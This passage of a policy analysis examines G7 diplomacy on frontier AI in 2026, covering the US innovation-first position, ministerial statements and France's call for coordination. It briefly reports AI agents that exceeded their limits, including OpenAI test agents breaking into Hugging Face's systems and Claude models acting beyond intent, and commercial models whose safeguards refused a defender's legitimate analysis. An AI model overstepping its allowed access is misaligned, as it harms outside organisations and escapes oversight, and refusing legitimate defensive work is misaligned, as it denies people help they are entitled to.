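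The Claude incidents fall further short. Each run involved a single agent that stuck to its exercise, and none of Anthropic's prompts specified which systems were off limits. These models did things nobody intended, and no one was watching closely enough to stop them.

People were also misusing AI during this period. On 8 September, Google's threat intelligence group described a suspected criminal who built a team of AI agents and compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). Parts of the operation ran without a human operator, but it was still misuse because the agents stole on a person's instructions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, influence campaigns,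 surveillance, fraud and biological misuse.

A victim may be unable to tell which of the two it is facing. Hugging Face thought its intruder was an attacker using either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and change. The mistake came to light only because OpenAI traced the activity on its own side. If the target had been a government ministry at a tense moment, officials might have spent those days suspecting a hostile state.

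The remedies can also interfere with each other. When Hugging Face asked leading commercial models to help analyse the attack, their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender handling malicious code from a criminal. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Washington's June order against Anthropic was likewise meant to prevent misuse, in this case by foreign users. It could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because that attack involved an American company running its own models, and the model that did most of the damage had not been released.

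### First reactions in national capitals

American politicians responded first. In August Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) published a letter on the Meta incident that called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose. It called the companies' references to "misconfigurations" unacceptable given the high stakes. A group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company. Meanwhile, the White House was discussing a voluntary cybersecurity testing scheme with the developers.

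Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said on 22 September that he had talked to his counterparts abroad about setting up an AI safety organisation, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Three weeks later, Canada and Britain renewed a partnership between their AI institutes. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists information sharing on frontier risks, coordinated evaluations and possible staff exchanges. Two governments with similar institutes can arrange this fairly easily, but it is harder for the whole G7 because most of the leading developers are in one member country.

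### The finance ministers' exercises

The G7's finance ministers and central bank governors met in Bangkok on 15 October. At Évian, the G7 leaders had asked them to examine AI's risks to the financial sector (MLex, *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks*, 2026). The next day Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the G7 intended to hold tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through how each of them would respond to an imagined emergency.

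EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) describes banks as a concern because AI can shorten the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack, and because many banks depend on the same suppliers, so one failure can spread. The G7 Cyber Expert Group, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and supervisors, had already simulated a large cyberattack across the member countries on 18 May. Officials had set no date for the new exercises.

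An exercise is one of the easier things for the G7 to agree on, because no member has to accept a new rule. It can still be useful, since practice is a reasonable way to get better at decisions like the one on 27 June, when OpenAI staff misjudged an alarm and let the test continue.

### The digital ministers' meeting of 20 October

The digital ministers met online on 20 October to discuss AI security and the protection of minors. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined them for the discussion of minors. Only the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, joined the G7 members for the discussion of frontier AI, in which the United States and the EU both took part. France issued a chair's statement on frontier AI.

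According to 春夏冬, who worked from the Japanese government's provisional translation, the statement names cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological and radiological capabilities as forms of misuse. It also lists cybersecurity problems and unintended model behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. This careful wording would fit the summer's incidents well, since the behaviour was plainly unintended and the loss of control was at most partial.

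The ministers discussed what developers could do to find and reduce risks at every stage of a model's life, including before release. OpenAI did not intend to release the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, and one of the Claude incidents involved an internal research model, so a rule that applied only after release would not have covered either incident.

The statement calls for G7 members to take a coordinated and convergent approach to understanding, identifying and sharing information about risks and incidents. A working system would need rules on what counts as an incident, how quickly a developer must report one, and which governments are told. The public learned of Google's incident about four months after it happened, and of Anthropic's January incident after eight. Anthropic had not known about its own incident, so a reporting deadline would have achieved nothing without a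 duty to look for incidents. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's alarm of 27 June would have counted, since the staff on duty saw no reason to stop the test. Governments and companies returned to incident reporting in the Paris Call on 9 November.

The statement favours existing bodies for the practical work, with developers and independent experts cooperating voluntarily. It names national institutes, an international network of government bodies that measure and evaluate advanced AI, several standards organisations, an OECD working party and the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process. This is more modest than the organisation Solomon talked about a month earlier. 春夏冬 argues that this approach suits Japan because a new body would start a contest over who designs and leads it, whereas Japan can offer the Hiroshima framework as it stands. Japan's minister, Hisayuki Fujii, told the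 meeting that the Hiroshima process should adapt quickly to new risks, and offered cooperation on risk assessment and information sharing.

The only new structure in the statement is the dedicated high-level group, which remained an option. The G7's existing channels divide the subject among digital ministries, cybersecurity agencies, financial authorities and foreign ministries. An attack like the one on Hugging Face could concern all of them within a day, and each would start with different information. A group of senior officials who already knew each other could combine that information faster, but it would not remove the divisions inside each government. 春夏冬 points out that Japan would have to settle in advance how its ministries would work together if it wanted a say from the start.

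### From a joint declaration to a chair's statement

The United States took part in the Paris meeting of 29 May, where the digital ministers adopted their joint declaration (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting*, 2026). The declaration, issued in all the ministers' names (G7, 2026), covers four subjects. The part on AI security refers to "secure, responsible and trustworthy AI" and avoids the word "safety". The UK government's *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026) nevertheless lists "AI safety" first among the commitments, which seems to reflect the UK's own preferred reading of the text.

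| | 29 May | 20 October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Form | Joint declaration by all the ministers | Chair's statement by France |
| Setting | Ministerial meeting in Paris | Online follow-up |
| Risks from the models themselves | Design flaws and cybersecurity vulnerabilities | Cybersecurity problems, and unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control |
| Misuse | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological and radiological capabilities | The same |
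| Sharing knowledge | Discussions to make risk assessment frameworks easier to compare | A coordinated approach to sharing information on risks and incidents |
| Coordination | Existing initiatives, above all the Hiroshima AI Process | Existing initiatives, with a high-level group as an option |

The content thus became more specific, although the form became weaker. The summer's incidents may have prompted the new wording on loss of control and incident sharing, and the timing fits. But the May declaration had also included a promise of further discussions on assessing risk during the French presidency, and those might have led to similar language even without the incidents.

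The October statement is a summary by the chair, so its wording does not commit the United States or any other government. That does not mean any of them refused to sign a declaration. A chair's summary is an unsurprising result for an online follow-up to May's full ministerial meeting, which produced a declaration on four subjects. The May commitments remain in place, since the October statement builds on them.

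The only sign of disagreement is the line calling frontier AI's risks global by nature, which is attributed to France alone. Drafters often attribute a sentence to one government when another objects to it, and a government wary of international rules might well have objected to this one. But France may also have added the line without asking the others to adopt it. Either way, the governments were not opposed to all joint texts on the subject, because three weeks later they included frontier models in the foreign ministers' joint declaration.

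## The United States position: innovation first

Marco Rubio landed near Paris on 9 November and posted on X that the meeting would focus on real accountability at the UN and on an approach that puts innovation first to secure the future of superintelligence. This wording is translated back into English from the Russian version of the post in *Рубио заявил, что на встрече G7 обсудят работу ООН и развитие ИИ* (2026), published by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. The Trump administration has held an "innovation-first" view since its first weeks in office, meaning that it thinks governments should put the development and adoption of AI ahead of new rules on it.

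### Rubio's statements around the meeting

The "we" in Rubio's post could mean the American delegation or all the ministers. Solórzano (2026), in *Marco Rubio lleva al G7 debate sobre la ONU y la IA*, takes it to mean all seven countries but also describes the two subjects as an agenda Rubio hoped to promote. The safest reading is that the post states what Washington wanted from the meeting.

The day before, as he left for France, Rubio had named a different priority, writing that the United States would "press for greater burden sharing from our partners", meaning that allies should do more about the world's crises. Free Press Journal's *'Global Security Demands Decisive Action'* (2026) quotes the post, which does not mention AI. *Rubio will discuss Iran, Ukraine, AI and more with G7 allies* (Lee, 2026) quotes what he told reporters in Florida before his flight about security guarantees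 for Ukraine, the stalled diplomacy with Iran and the International Criminal Court, but nothing about AI.

When the meeting ended on 10 November, a reporter asked Rubio whether the United States and China had seriously discussed guardrails for AI. Rubio said the two governments had talked at a technical level and listened to each other's views, but that the matter was "still a work in progress" (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026).

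| Date | Occasion | Main subjects | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 November | Post on departure | Burden sharing, global crises | Not mentioned |
| 8 November | Remarks to reporters in Florida | The midterms, Ukraine, Iran, the International Criminal Court | Not in the remarks that Lee quotes |
| 9 November | Post on arrival | Accountability at the UN, AI | Innovation first, to secure the future of superintelligence |
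| 10 November | Questions after the meeting | China, a possible meeting with Russia and China on nuclear weapons | Technical talks with China, nothing to announce |

Reporters gave AI more prominence than Rubio did. *Marco Rubio Attends G7 Foreign Ministers' Meeting. Here Are His Priorities* (Curtis, 2026) put it first, ahead of Iran, Ukraine and UN reform. Rubio's own remarks suggest that AI mattered to him but that the wars took up more of his attention. In those remarks he raised AI unprompted only once, in half a sentence, and did not explain what an innovation-first approach would require of the other six governments.

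### What "superintelligence" meant

In AI research, superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work. Rubio was probably using the term as a new name for AI in general.

Trump announced the name "super intelligence" in his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September. He said that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake and it is not fake", and that all US documents would use the new name from then on. Walker (2026) reports in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* that Trump had been asking his followers on Truth Social to vote on a new name, and that "superior intelligence" won at least one of the polls. A week after the speech, Trump signed an executive order to replace the old term, as the White House announced in *Fact Sheet: President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

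The order applies only to federal agencies, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ is ‘the enemy’*. The State Department is one of them, so its head had a reason to write "superintelligence" where he would once have written "AI". Solórzano also explains the word as the White House's term for AI. But the change was far from complete. In October, when Trump called anyone who said "AI" the enemy, Scribner (2026) noted in *Trump: Anyone saying "AI" is "THE ENEMY!"* that the White House still used the term itself. The menu on the fact sheet's web page lists "Lead the World in AI" as a top priority.

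RIA Novosti describes the term as Trump's name for a new stage in the technology's development. Walker thought it unclear whether Trump meant it as researchers do, and the White House did not immediately answer her question. Even so, it would be a mistake to read Rubio's post as a forecast that machines will soon outthink people, or as a policy for that event.

The double meaning of "superintelligence" could cause trouble in negotiations, because a promise to restrict it would cover a hypothetical future system in the researchers' sense but existing software such as spam filters in the American sense. The G7 ministers avoided the problem by referring to frontier models in the title of their section on the subject.

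### From Vance's speech to Trump's

Vice President JD Vance set out the position at an earlier meeting in Paris, the AI Action Summit of February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and criticized European rules on online content and privacy for burdening American companies. He added that this did not mean all safety concerns "go out the window".

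About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. Britain complained that the text was too vague about global governance and did not adequately address national security. Vance's speech suggests that the United States had nearly the opposite concern, that governments were already too eager to govern AI.

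In July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan, which names the G7 among the many international bodies that had proposed frameworks for governing AI. The plan supports cooperation between like-minded countries, but says that too many of these efforts had favoured burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, or had come under the influence of Chinese companies.

That September, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, took the argument to the UN Security Council, saying that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The UN was then setting up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. Neither body could regulate a company, but the administration saw them as a step in that direction. This history helps explain why Rubio mentioned UN accountability and AI in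 the same sentence. In the same week as Kratsios's speech, however, Trump showed that he was willing to use AI in an international regime, provided the United States led it. He told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with an AI verification system that everyone could trust.

In his September 2026 speech, Trump said that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said. Trump's position is the same as Kratsios's, though he stated it in cruder language.

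By then, American developers had admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. Walker links Trump's campaign for a new name to protests over data centres, fears about jobs and warnings from researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI. The government had also begun to examine the most capable models before release. In May it had joined the other G7 members in a declaration on AI misuse, which it could accept partly because the text promised a "pro-innovation approach".

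### The case for building first

American officials give four reasons for putting innovation first: the benefits of the technology, the drawbacks of early rules, competition with China, and the danger of giving authority to international bodies.

Trump expects AI to be "bigger than the industrial revolution". If he is even roughly right, people lose a great deal when AI is delayed. A rule that holds back a useful system for two years deprives people of whatever it would have done for them in that time, and most of them never find out what they missed. Harm from a system already in use is visible and someone gets blamed for it, so officials who want to avoid blame will tend to regulate too much. This argument is good for ordinary uses of AI, where a mistake is usually small enough to correct. It is much weaker for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because one failure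 might outweigh years of benefits.

Vance opposed early rules partly because of who would write them. He told the Paris summit that when a large established company asks for safety regulation, officials should ask whether it would serve the public or the company. He would presumably have asked the same about Sam Altman's request to the G7 leaders at Évian for international rules. Big firms can afford lawyers and compliance staff that new firms often cannot. Early rules also rely on guesses about how a technology will develop. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the obligations for high-risk systems because the technical standards were not ready.

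But rules can exempt small companies. A requirement that applies only to the most capable models affects only the few developers who can afford to train them. Developers could also have prevented some of this year's failures without predicting what AI will look like in 2030, for example by checking whether a hacking test had an open connection to the internet.

Competition with China is probably the most persuasive of the four arguments in Washington. According to Walker, Trump presented it at the UN as an existential race that the United States must win. Officials reason that if America slowed down alone, an authoritarian rival would still develop the same abilities, and other countries would build their hospitals, banks and ministries around Chinese systems. Vance warned in 2025 that partnering with such regimes on technology means depending on a government that wants to get into your infrastructure.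 Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that China is already trying to attract other countries with open-source AI. In one small example, Hugging Face ended up analysing the break-in with GLM-5.2, a model from a Chinese developer.

A race still does not justify every form of haste, because a country gains little from being first with a system it cannot control or protect from theft. An American lead is also of little use to allies if they cannot rely on American models, which was the problem after the June order against Anthropic.

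The American objection to international bodies is about consent. A UN regulator would answer to China and Russia as well as to the democracies, and inspectors with real powers might learn how the best American models work. Lee reports that Rubio made a similar point before he flew to Paris, when he said that the International Criminal Court has no jurisdiction over citizens of countries that have not joined it. After the G7 meeting he stated the principle more broadly: "We don't work for the global order. We don't work for other countries." He accepted that putting American interests first would often mean disagreeing with other governments.

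I find this objection convincing against a world regulator, but much less so against what the G7 had been discussing. The digital ministers' options in October were shared information, existing institutes and perhaps a group of senior officials, none of which would have given a foreign official power over an American laboratory. The summer's incidents also crossed borders, and a government cannot protect its companies from someone else's test if nobody tells it that the test is out of control.

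Trump also made a worse argument when he told the UN that the people who warn about AI are "the very same people" who predicted disaster from global warming, and compared both warnings to a hoax. The planet is warming, and many of the people who warn about AI build it for a living. They include the researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI whom Walker mentions, one of whom put the chance that AI destroys humanity above 10%. They may be wrong about AI, but their record on the climate is irrelevant to whether they are. In the same speech Trump said of AI that "we have to be careful", so even he does not seem to think the risk is entirely imaginary.

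### Talking to China about guardrails

Chinese President Xi Jinping arrived in the United States on 23 September, the day after Trump's speech. According to Roytburg, the two governments had just held their first dialogue on AI. Roytburg's headline contrasts Trump's public rejection of guardrails with the quiet talks about them.

The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate, because two governments can agree to warn each other about an accident, or to keep AI away from certain military decisions, without submitting to anyone else's authority. The United States negotiated with the Soviet Union on nuclear weapons in much this way. Rubio took the same approach in Paris when he said Trump wanted a meeting with Russia and China, potentially about nuclear weapons. Talks of this kind about AI are hard to reconcile with the claim that its dangers are a hoax, but a government can hold them and still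 refuse to accept a global regulator.

The talks had produced nothing to announce by 10 November, and Rubio described them only as an exchange of views. He thought the subject should come up at the next summit with China, and expected leaders to discuss it at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting and the G20.

Trump and Xi discussed AI at APEC in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, and Xi called on the two countries to deal with its security risks and keep it under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). They were partly addressing different questions, since Trump was rejecting worldwide regulation and Xi was proposing coordination between two states, which Washington had already begun. Xi also had an interest in sounding responsible to the countries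 that China hopes will use its models.

### A voluntary framework for testing

The administration has intervened more at home than its speeches imply. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Early access is meant to let officials look for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, while there is still time to fix a safeguard or warn the people who defend important systems. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

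In principle, voluntary early-access testing fits the innovation-first view quite well. It needs no new regulator, and its 30-day limit is short compared with the time needed to develop a frontier model. The government gets the information it most needs for national security, and a small company with an ordinary product does not have to do anything. Early access is also less than a full independent evaluation, because the developer can still release the model regardless of what the testers think.

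The framework became harder to call voluntary after the export-control order against Anthropic on 12 June and the request that OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6. In October 2026 Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, described these events in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice, even though the framework is described as voluntary.

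A licence requirement forbids an activity until an official permits it, and penalises anyone who goes ahead without permission. No published American rule does that for the release of an AI model. But a developer deciding whether to skip the voluntary review has to consider that Anthropic lost its newest products within hours of receiving a letter. A company with billions of dollars at stake will ask for approval first, even if it has never received such a letter, and will probably agree to limit a release if asked, so the effect is much the same as if the law required permission.

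There are reasons to doubt the comparison. Anthropic had already released its models, so officials were responding to a reported flaw rather than refusing permission in advance, and they lifted the restriction after 18 days. OpenAI received a request that it could in theory have declined. Two cases in one month may reflect an improvised response to a new kind of model rather than a settled system. These points may not reassure a developer planning its next release, because it cannot know whether officials will keep improvising.

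The administration appears not to have replied publicly to Lawfare's argument, and the closest thing to a reply is the order's statement that it requires no licence. In early November The Information reported, under the headline *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that the government would not disclose details of how the framework operates. Without those details, outsiders cannot check how many developers have taken part, what the testers look for, or whether any company has released a model against the testers' advice. Such a release would be the best evidence that the scheme is voluntary.

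The secrecy also weakens the administration's own case against regulation. Vance worried that rules would favour large companies with influence in government, but an informal system also favours companies with contacts there, such as a developer whose chief executive had lunch with the president at Évian. A published licensing law would at least give lesser-known newcomers criteria and deadlines they could read, and a right of appeal.

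"Innovation first" describes the US administration's attitude to other people's rules better than its attitude to its own powers. The administration opposes binding laws made in advance, particularly by foreigners, but keeps the freedom to intervene quickly when officials see a threat. Rubio's statement that "we work for the United States" explains both the rejection of a UN role and the order that cut off foreign users, whereas the language of innovation explains only the rejection. His statement was the more useful guide for the ministers in Paris, because an American promise to leave AI alone would not have protected their countries' access to it.

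### How allies and commentators responded

Before the meeting, the Associated Press said differences among the allies were again likely to complicate the discussions, and Lee wrote that many allies would be eager to hear how Trump planned to proceed. These expectations were reasonable, but they don't show that the ministers argued at the meeting. Lee names Ukraine, NATO and the International Criminal Court as the issues on which the administration has unsettled its G7 partners, but he does not mention AI among them.

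No other minister seems to have replied publicly to Rubio's post about innovation and superintelligence. Some may still have disagreed with him, since ministers often keep such disagreements for the closed session. But without a public reply, it would be unfair to describe the meeting as a public clash over AI.

Most of the documented disagreement comes from other occasions. Macron had called for international regulation at Évian in June, while Trump rejected it at the UN in September and again in Shenzhen. In Paris, the clearest sign was that the United States did not sign the Paris Call, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was at the Élysée. In mid-September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned about the consequences of losing control of AI, according to a RIA Novosti headline. Less than a week later, Trump told the General Assembly that such fears were a hoax. None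 of this was a response to Rubio, but it shows how far Washington's position was from that of some of the governments and institutions it was dealing with.

Commentators have mostly written about Trump, whose statements are longer and more colourful than Rubio's. In September, Walker judged that Trump was "all in" on American dominance in AI, even though advisers had warned him that public distrust of the technology could hurt Republicans in the midterms. The Republicans lost Congress, but the Associated Press attributes the defeat partly to the war in Iran and other unpopular policies, and does not single out AI. The result therefore gave Trump no clear reason to change course on it. His first major appointment afterwards was Stephen Miller, a hard-line supporter, as chief of staff. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), which covered Trump's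 speech in Shenzhen nine days after the Paris meeting, has much the same headline as reports from September.

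## The session with invited partners and France's call for coordination

The ministers discussed AI with their invited partners on Monday 9 November, the first day of the Paris meeting. The date comes from an Egyptian foreign ministry account of the session that several Cairo newspapers printed that evening. فيتو's *وزير الخارجية يستعرض رؤية مصر لحوكمة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالاجتماع الوزاري لمجموعة السبع* (2026) dates the Egyptian minister's speech to that day, and الوطن's *عبدالعاطي يشارك في الاجتماع الوزاري لمجموعة السبع* (2026) had the same text online before 5 pm Paris time. On the second day, France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called for a new kind of coordination on AI that would include foreign ministers.

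### The guests

The guests were Andrii Sybiha of Ukraine, Mauro Vieira of Brazil, Prince Faisal bin Farhan of Saudi Arabia, Badr Abdelatty of Egypt, Cho Hyun of South Korea and the head of the World Food Programme. A photograph in Boursorama's *Au G7 à Paris, le ton se veut conciliant* (2026) shows Barrot greeting Rubio, Miliband, Tajani and the Brazilian, Saudi and South Korean ministers on the Monday. At least three of the guests were therefore at the meeting on the day of the AI session, though the photograph does not prove that they attended it or spoke.

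France seems to have chosen its guests more because of the wars than because of AI. The German Federal Foreign Office expected Sybiha to bring Kyiv's view to the talks on Ukraine, and mentioned the Egyptian and Saudi ministers in connection with the Middle East. India was not on the list. A list based on AI alone would probably have included it, because it had hosted a global AI summit in February and joined part of the digital ministers' meeting in October.

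It is unclear exactly what France asked the guests to address. Germany expected a discussion of "the effects of artificial intelligence on peace and security", which suggests cyberattacks and weapons. Egypt, however, described a session on AI governance, which suggests an argument about who makes the rules, and Abdelatty spoke mostly about the rules.

### Egypt: development and a voice in the rules

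Abdelatty began by calling AI a main driver of economic growth and of innovation in health, education, agriculture and public administration, and said it had to serve people. He then described Egypt's National Council for AI, national strategy, and governance framework, which was adopted for 2026. The government wants to use AI in public services, work with private companies and support research.

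Abdelatty also asked for a larger role for countries outside the G7. Egypt had helped draft the African Union's AI strategy and contributed to similar Arab initiatives. He wanted African and Arab countries to take a real part in both developing and governing the technology, in a way that respected their own priorities. He called for inclusive and balanced international frameworks that would let every country benefit. He also praised the UN's work and welcomed its new independent scientific panel on AI and its new global dialogue on AI governance. الشروق's *وزير الخارجية يستعرض رؤية مصر لحوكمة الذكاء الاصطناعي أمام مجموعة السبع* (2026) likewise presented the speech as Egypt's vision of AI governance.

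This was consistent with what Egypt had heard and said in June, when President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi joined the G7 leaders and company executives for the AI session at Évian. His spokesman, whose summary appears in فيتو's *السيسي يشارك في جلسة "ضمان نشر آمن وسريع وفعال للذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), said the participants agreed that each country needed a clear roadmap and a body of law for AI, and that countries had to coordinate better. In November Abdelatty could point to a council, a strategy and a framework as evidence that Egypt was doing its part.

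The ministry's account of the speech does not mention cyberattacks, weapons or loss of control, though Abdelatty may have said more about security than the ministry chose to publish. The emphasis makes sense for Egypt, which does not build frontier models and has little say over the companies that do. Its dependence on decisions made elsewhere is also a security problem. Washington's June order against Anthropic cut off users in Cairo as well as in Paris, and Egypt has less influence in Washington than France does.

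The speech was less specific about remedies. It contained no published request for computing power, access to particular models or a seat on a particular body, so the G7 ministers had little to accept or refuse. The UN bodies that Abdelatty praised deal only with non-military uses of AI, so they cannot take up much of the peace and security agenda that Berlin had described. The Trump administration also opposes a UN role in governing AI. It is not known whether Rubio answered Abdelatty.

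### South Korea and the other guests

South Korea attended at France's invitation, as it had in March. The Korea Herald's *FM Cho to attend G7 foreign ministers' meeting in Paris next week* (2026) quotes ministry spokesperson Park Doo-soon as saying that the country wanted a stronger partnership with the G7 and a better standing as "a globally responsible country". The ministry expected AI to be on the agenda but did not announce a position on it.

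Cho did discuss technology on the margins of the meeting. On Monday he and Barrot agreed to expand cooperation in areas such as high-tech industries, according to The Korea Herald's *Top diplomats of S. Korea, France discuss ties, Ukraine war* (2026). He also met Rubio and Anand separately, and Haberler's *Güney Kore Dışişleri Bakanı Cho, Paris'te Rubio ve Anand ile görüştü* (2026) lists AI, defence and supply chains among the subjects of those talks. All these talks concerned South Korea's relations with individual countries, so they are weak evidence of what Cho told the expanded session.

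President Lee Jae Myung's remarks at Évian are a better guide to Seoul's thinking. He stressed that all countries should share the benefits of progress in AI and grow together, as South Korea's official website reported in *President proposes sharing of AI with world, has chat with Trump* (2026). That is close to Egypt's position, but Egypt mostly has to appeal to fairness, while South Korea can offer the G7 something in return for a voice. Its companies make much of the memory that AI chips need, and in 2024 it hosted a global AI summit at which leading developers made safety commitments.

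It is unclear what positions Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine took on AI in Paris, but their circumstances suggest they would have wanted different things. In 2025 Brazil chaired the BRICS group of emerging economies, whose leaders adopted a statement that year that put the UN at the centre of AI governance. Saudi Arabia is building large data centres and needs American permission to import the best chips for them. Ukraine uses AI in its drones and has faced Russian cyberattacks for years, so Sybiha could have spoken about military use from experience.

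### Barrot's proposal

Barrot made his call on 10 November, in remarks that also covered the danger of renewed attacks between the United States and Iran. Haberler's *Fransa Dışişleri Bakanı Barrot, G7'de yapay zeka için yeni koordinasyon istedi* (2026) reports that he said the G7 had discussed AI and that the subject needed a new form of coordination that also involved foreign ministers. He knew the existing arrangements from his time as France's digital minister, which ended in early 2024.

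France had apparently already tried to get something like this. Four days before the meeting, *Μπλόκο των ΗΠΑ στη γαλλική πρωτοβουλία για την ασφάλεια της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (Κουνέλη, 2026) cited a Politico report that the United States had rejected a French proposal for a joint G7 group to assess the risks of AI and exchange information about them. This may have been the high-level group that the French chair's October statement had recorded as an option, or a later version of it. If so, American opposition would explain why the group remained only an option.

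The report is second-hand and leaves unclear whether Barrot had the same group in mind on 10 November, but it gives the best available idea of what French-style coordination would involve. Governments would compare their assessments of the most capable models and tell each other when something went wrong. Barrot added that diplomats should take part in this work, as well as digital and technical officials.

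They were included because of how France had framed the subject. If frontier AI affects peace and security, the ministers who deal with war, sanctions and arms control have to understand it before a crisis. President Macron had made a related argument in June, when he called for better regulation of AI at the close of the Évian summit and warned against "non-cooperation between democracies", according to Médias24's *G7 : Macron plaide pour une régulation de l'IA* (2026). The warning came five days after Washington's order against Anthropic.

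It is unclear whether any other minister endorsed Barrot's proposal. Global Affairs Canada had announced that Anand's discussions would be a chance for G7 partners to "strengthen coordination", but the phrase covered Haiti, Ukraine and hybrid threats as well as AI, so it cannot count as support for a new body.

### What foreign ministries could add

Foreign ministries would be most useful after an accident that looked like an attack. Suppose the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had entered a French ministry's network instead. France's cybersecurity agency could have studied the intrusion, and an AI institute could have helped work out what kind of model was behind it, but neither could have spoken for France to another government. If officials in Paris suspected Moscow, an early call from the State Department might have prevented a false accusation or retaliation that was hard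 to reverse. Diplomats also have channels to Moscow and Beijing that digital ministers rarely use.

But the State Department would have had nothing to share before OpenAI recognized the agents as its own, several days after Hugging Face discovered the attack. Making developers look for and report such incidents is mainly a job for digital ministries and regulators, so a diplomatic channel would add little unless they make progress on this.

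Disputes over access are another obvious subject for diplomats, but foreign ministers don't always have authority over them. A group of foreign ministers alone would have included Rubio but not Lutnick, who signed the June order. This supports Barrot's wording, since he asked for coordination that includes foreign ministers, and a mixed group could bring in whichever officials controlled access. The other members would still have no power over an American export decision. At most, they might get notice of one and a chance to object before it took effect.

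Foreign ministries can also deal with countries like Egypt more easily than an AI institute can. Their diplomats already negotiate at the UN, where Abdelatty wants much of the work to happen, and they can link an agreement on AI to trade, aid or security. But they may start treating technical questions as bargaining chips. The result of a test of whether a model can help make a pathogen should not depend on a tariff dispute between two governments.

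### The objection of duplication

The G7 has no shortage of groups that could handle parts of this. Two of them already belong to the foreign ministers' own track.

| Existing channel | What it can do | What a new group might add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G7 digital ministers | Work with developers on risk assessment and incident reporting | Contact with governments outside the group during a crisis |
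| National AI institutes | Test models and share technical findings | Political decisions based on those findings |
| Ise-Shima Cyber Group | Discuss how states behave in cyberspace | AI accidents and disputes over access |
| G7 non-proliferation directors | Coordinate on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | A link to officials who test AI models |
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue | Assess evidence and discuss civilian AI with all UN members | Confidential or urgent exchanges |

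Foreign ministries can therefore discuss both main forms of misuse, cyberattacks and weapons, without a new body. Another group could make things worse if officials had to decide during a crisis which meeting to call. It could also set off the contest over leadership that 春夏冬 had warned about in October.

France can reasonably reply that the high-level group in its October statement was meant only to connect the existing tracks. Such a group would leave testing to the institutes and rules to the digital ministers. It would be worth having if each government named one senior official who could reach all the others and speak for every ministry at home. This is a fairly small reform and would not need a secretariat. The group would duplicate existing work only if its members also began writing their own principles and risk assessments, as the joint group described in the Politico report would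 apparently have done.

### The objection of narrow membership

Abdelatty's speech contains the other main objection, although he does not appear to have directed it at Barrot. He wanted frameworks that included all countries. Egypt has no permanent place in the G7 and attended the Paris meeting because France invited it. The United States will decide which countries to invite in 2027 and is not obliged to include Egypt.

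China's absence is a larger practical problem. Chinese developers produce the best open-weight models, so an arrangement limited to the G7 would not cover incidents that begin with those models. The United States has its own talks with China about AI, but the other six members would depend on what the Americans chose to tell them.

A small group has advantages. Its members already share intelligence and coordinate sanctions, and one of them, the United States, has jurisdiction over most of the leading developers. A wider forum might agree on very little, as the G20 foreign ministers had just shown in Atlanta. Macron's warning about democracies suggests that France wanted allies to coordinate among themselves first. But the expanded session did not quite fit that idea, because the guests included Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy.

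After Macron's separate meeting at the Élysée on 9 November, Britain wanted to take international norms on AI to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 includes China, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and South Korea. Egypt and Ukraine are not individual members, although the African Union is a member. General norms could reasonably start there, while a confidential warning about a dangerous model would be safer among fewer governments. The coordination Barrot called for and Britain's plan could therefore coexist, provided the G7 did not present its own decisions as rules for everyone else.

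### What came out of the session

The joint declaration published by the German Federal Foreign Office is in the names of only the seven G7 ministers and the EU's High Representative, so it is not evidence that Egypt or any other guest agreed with its section on frontier models. There does not appear to be a separate text from the session with the guests.

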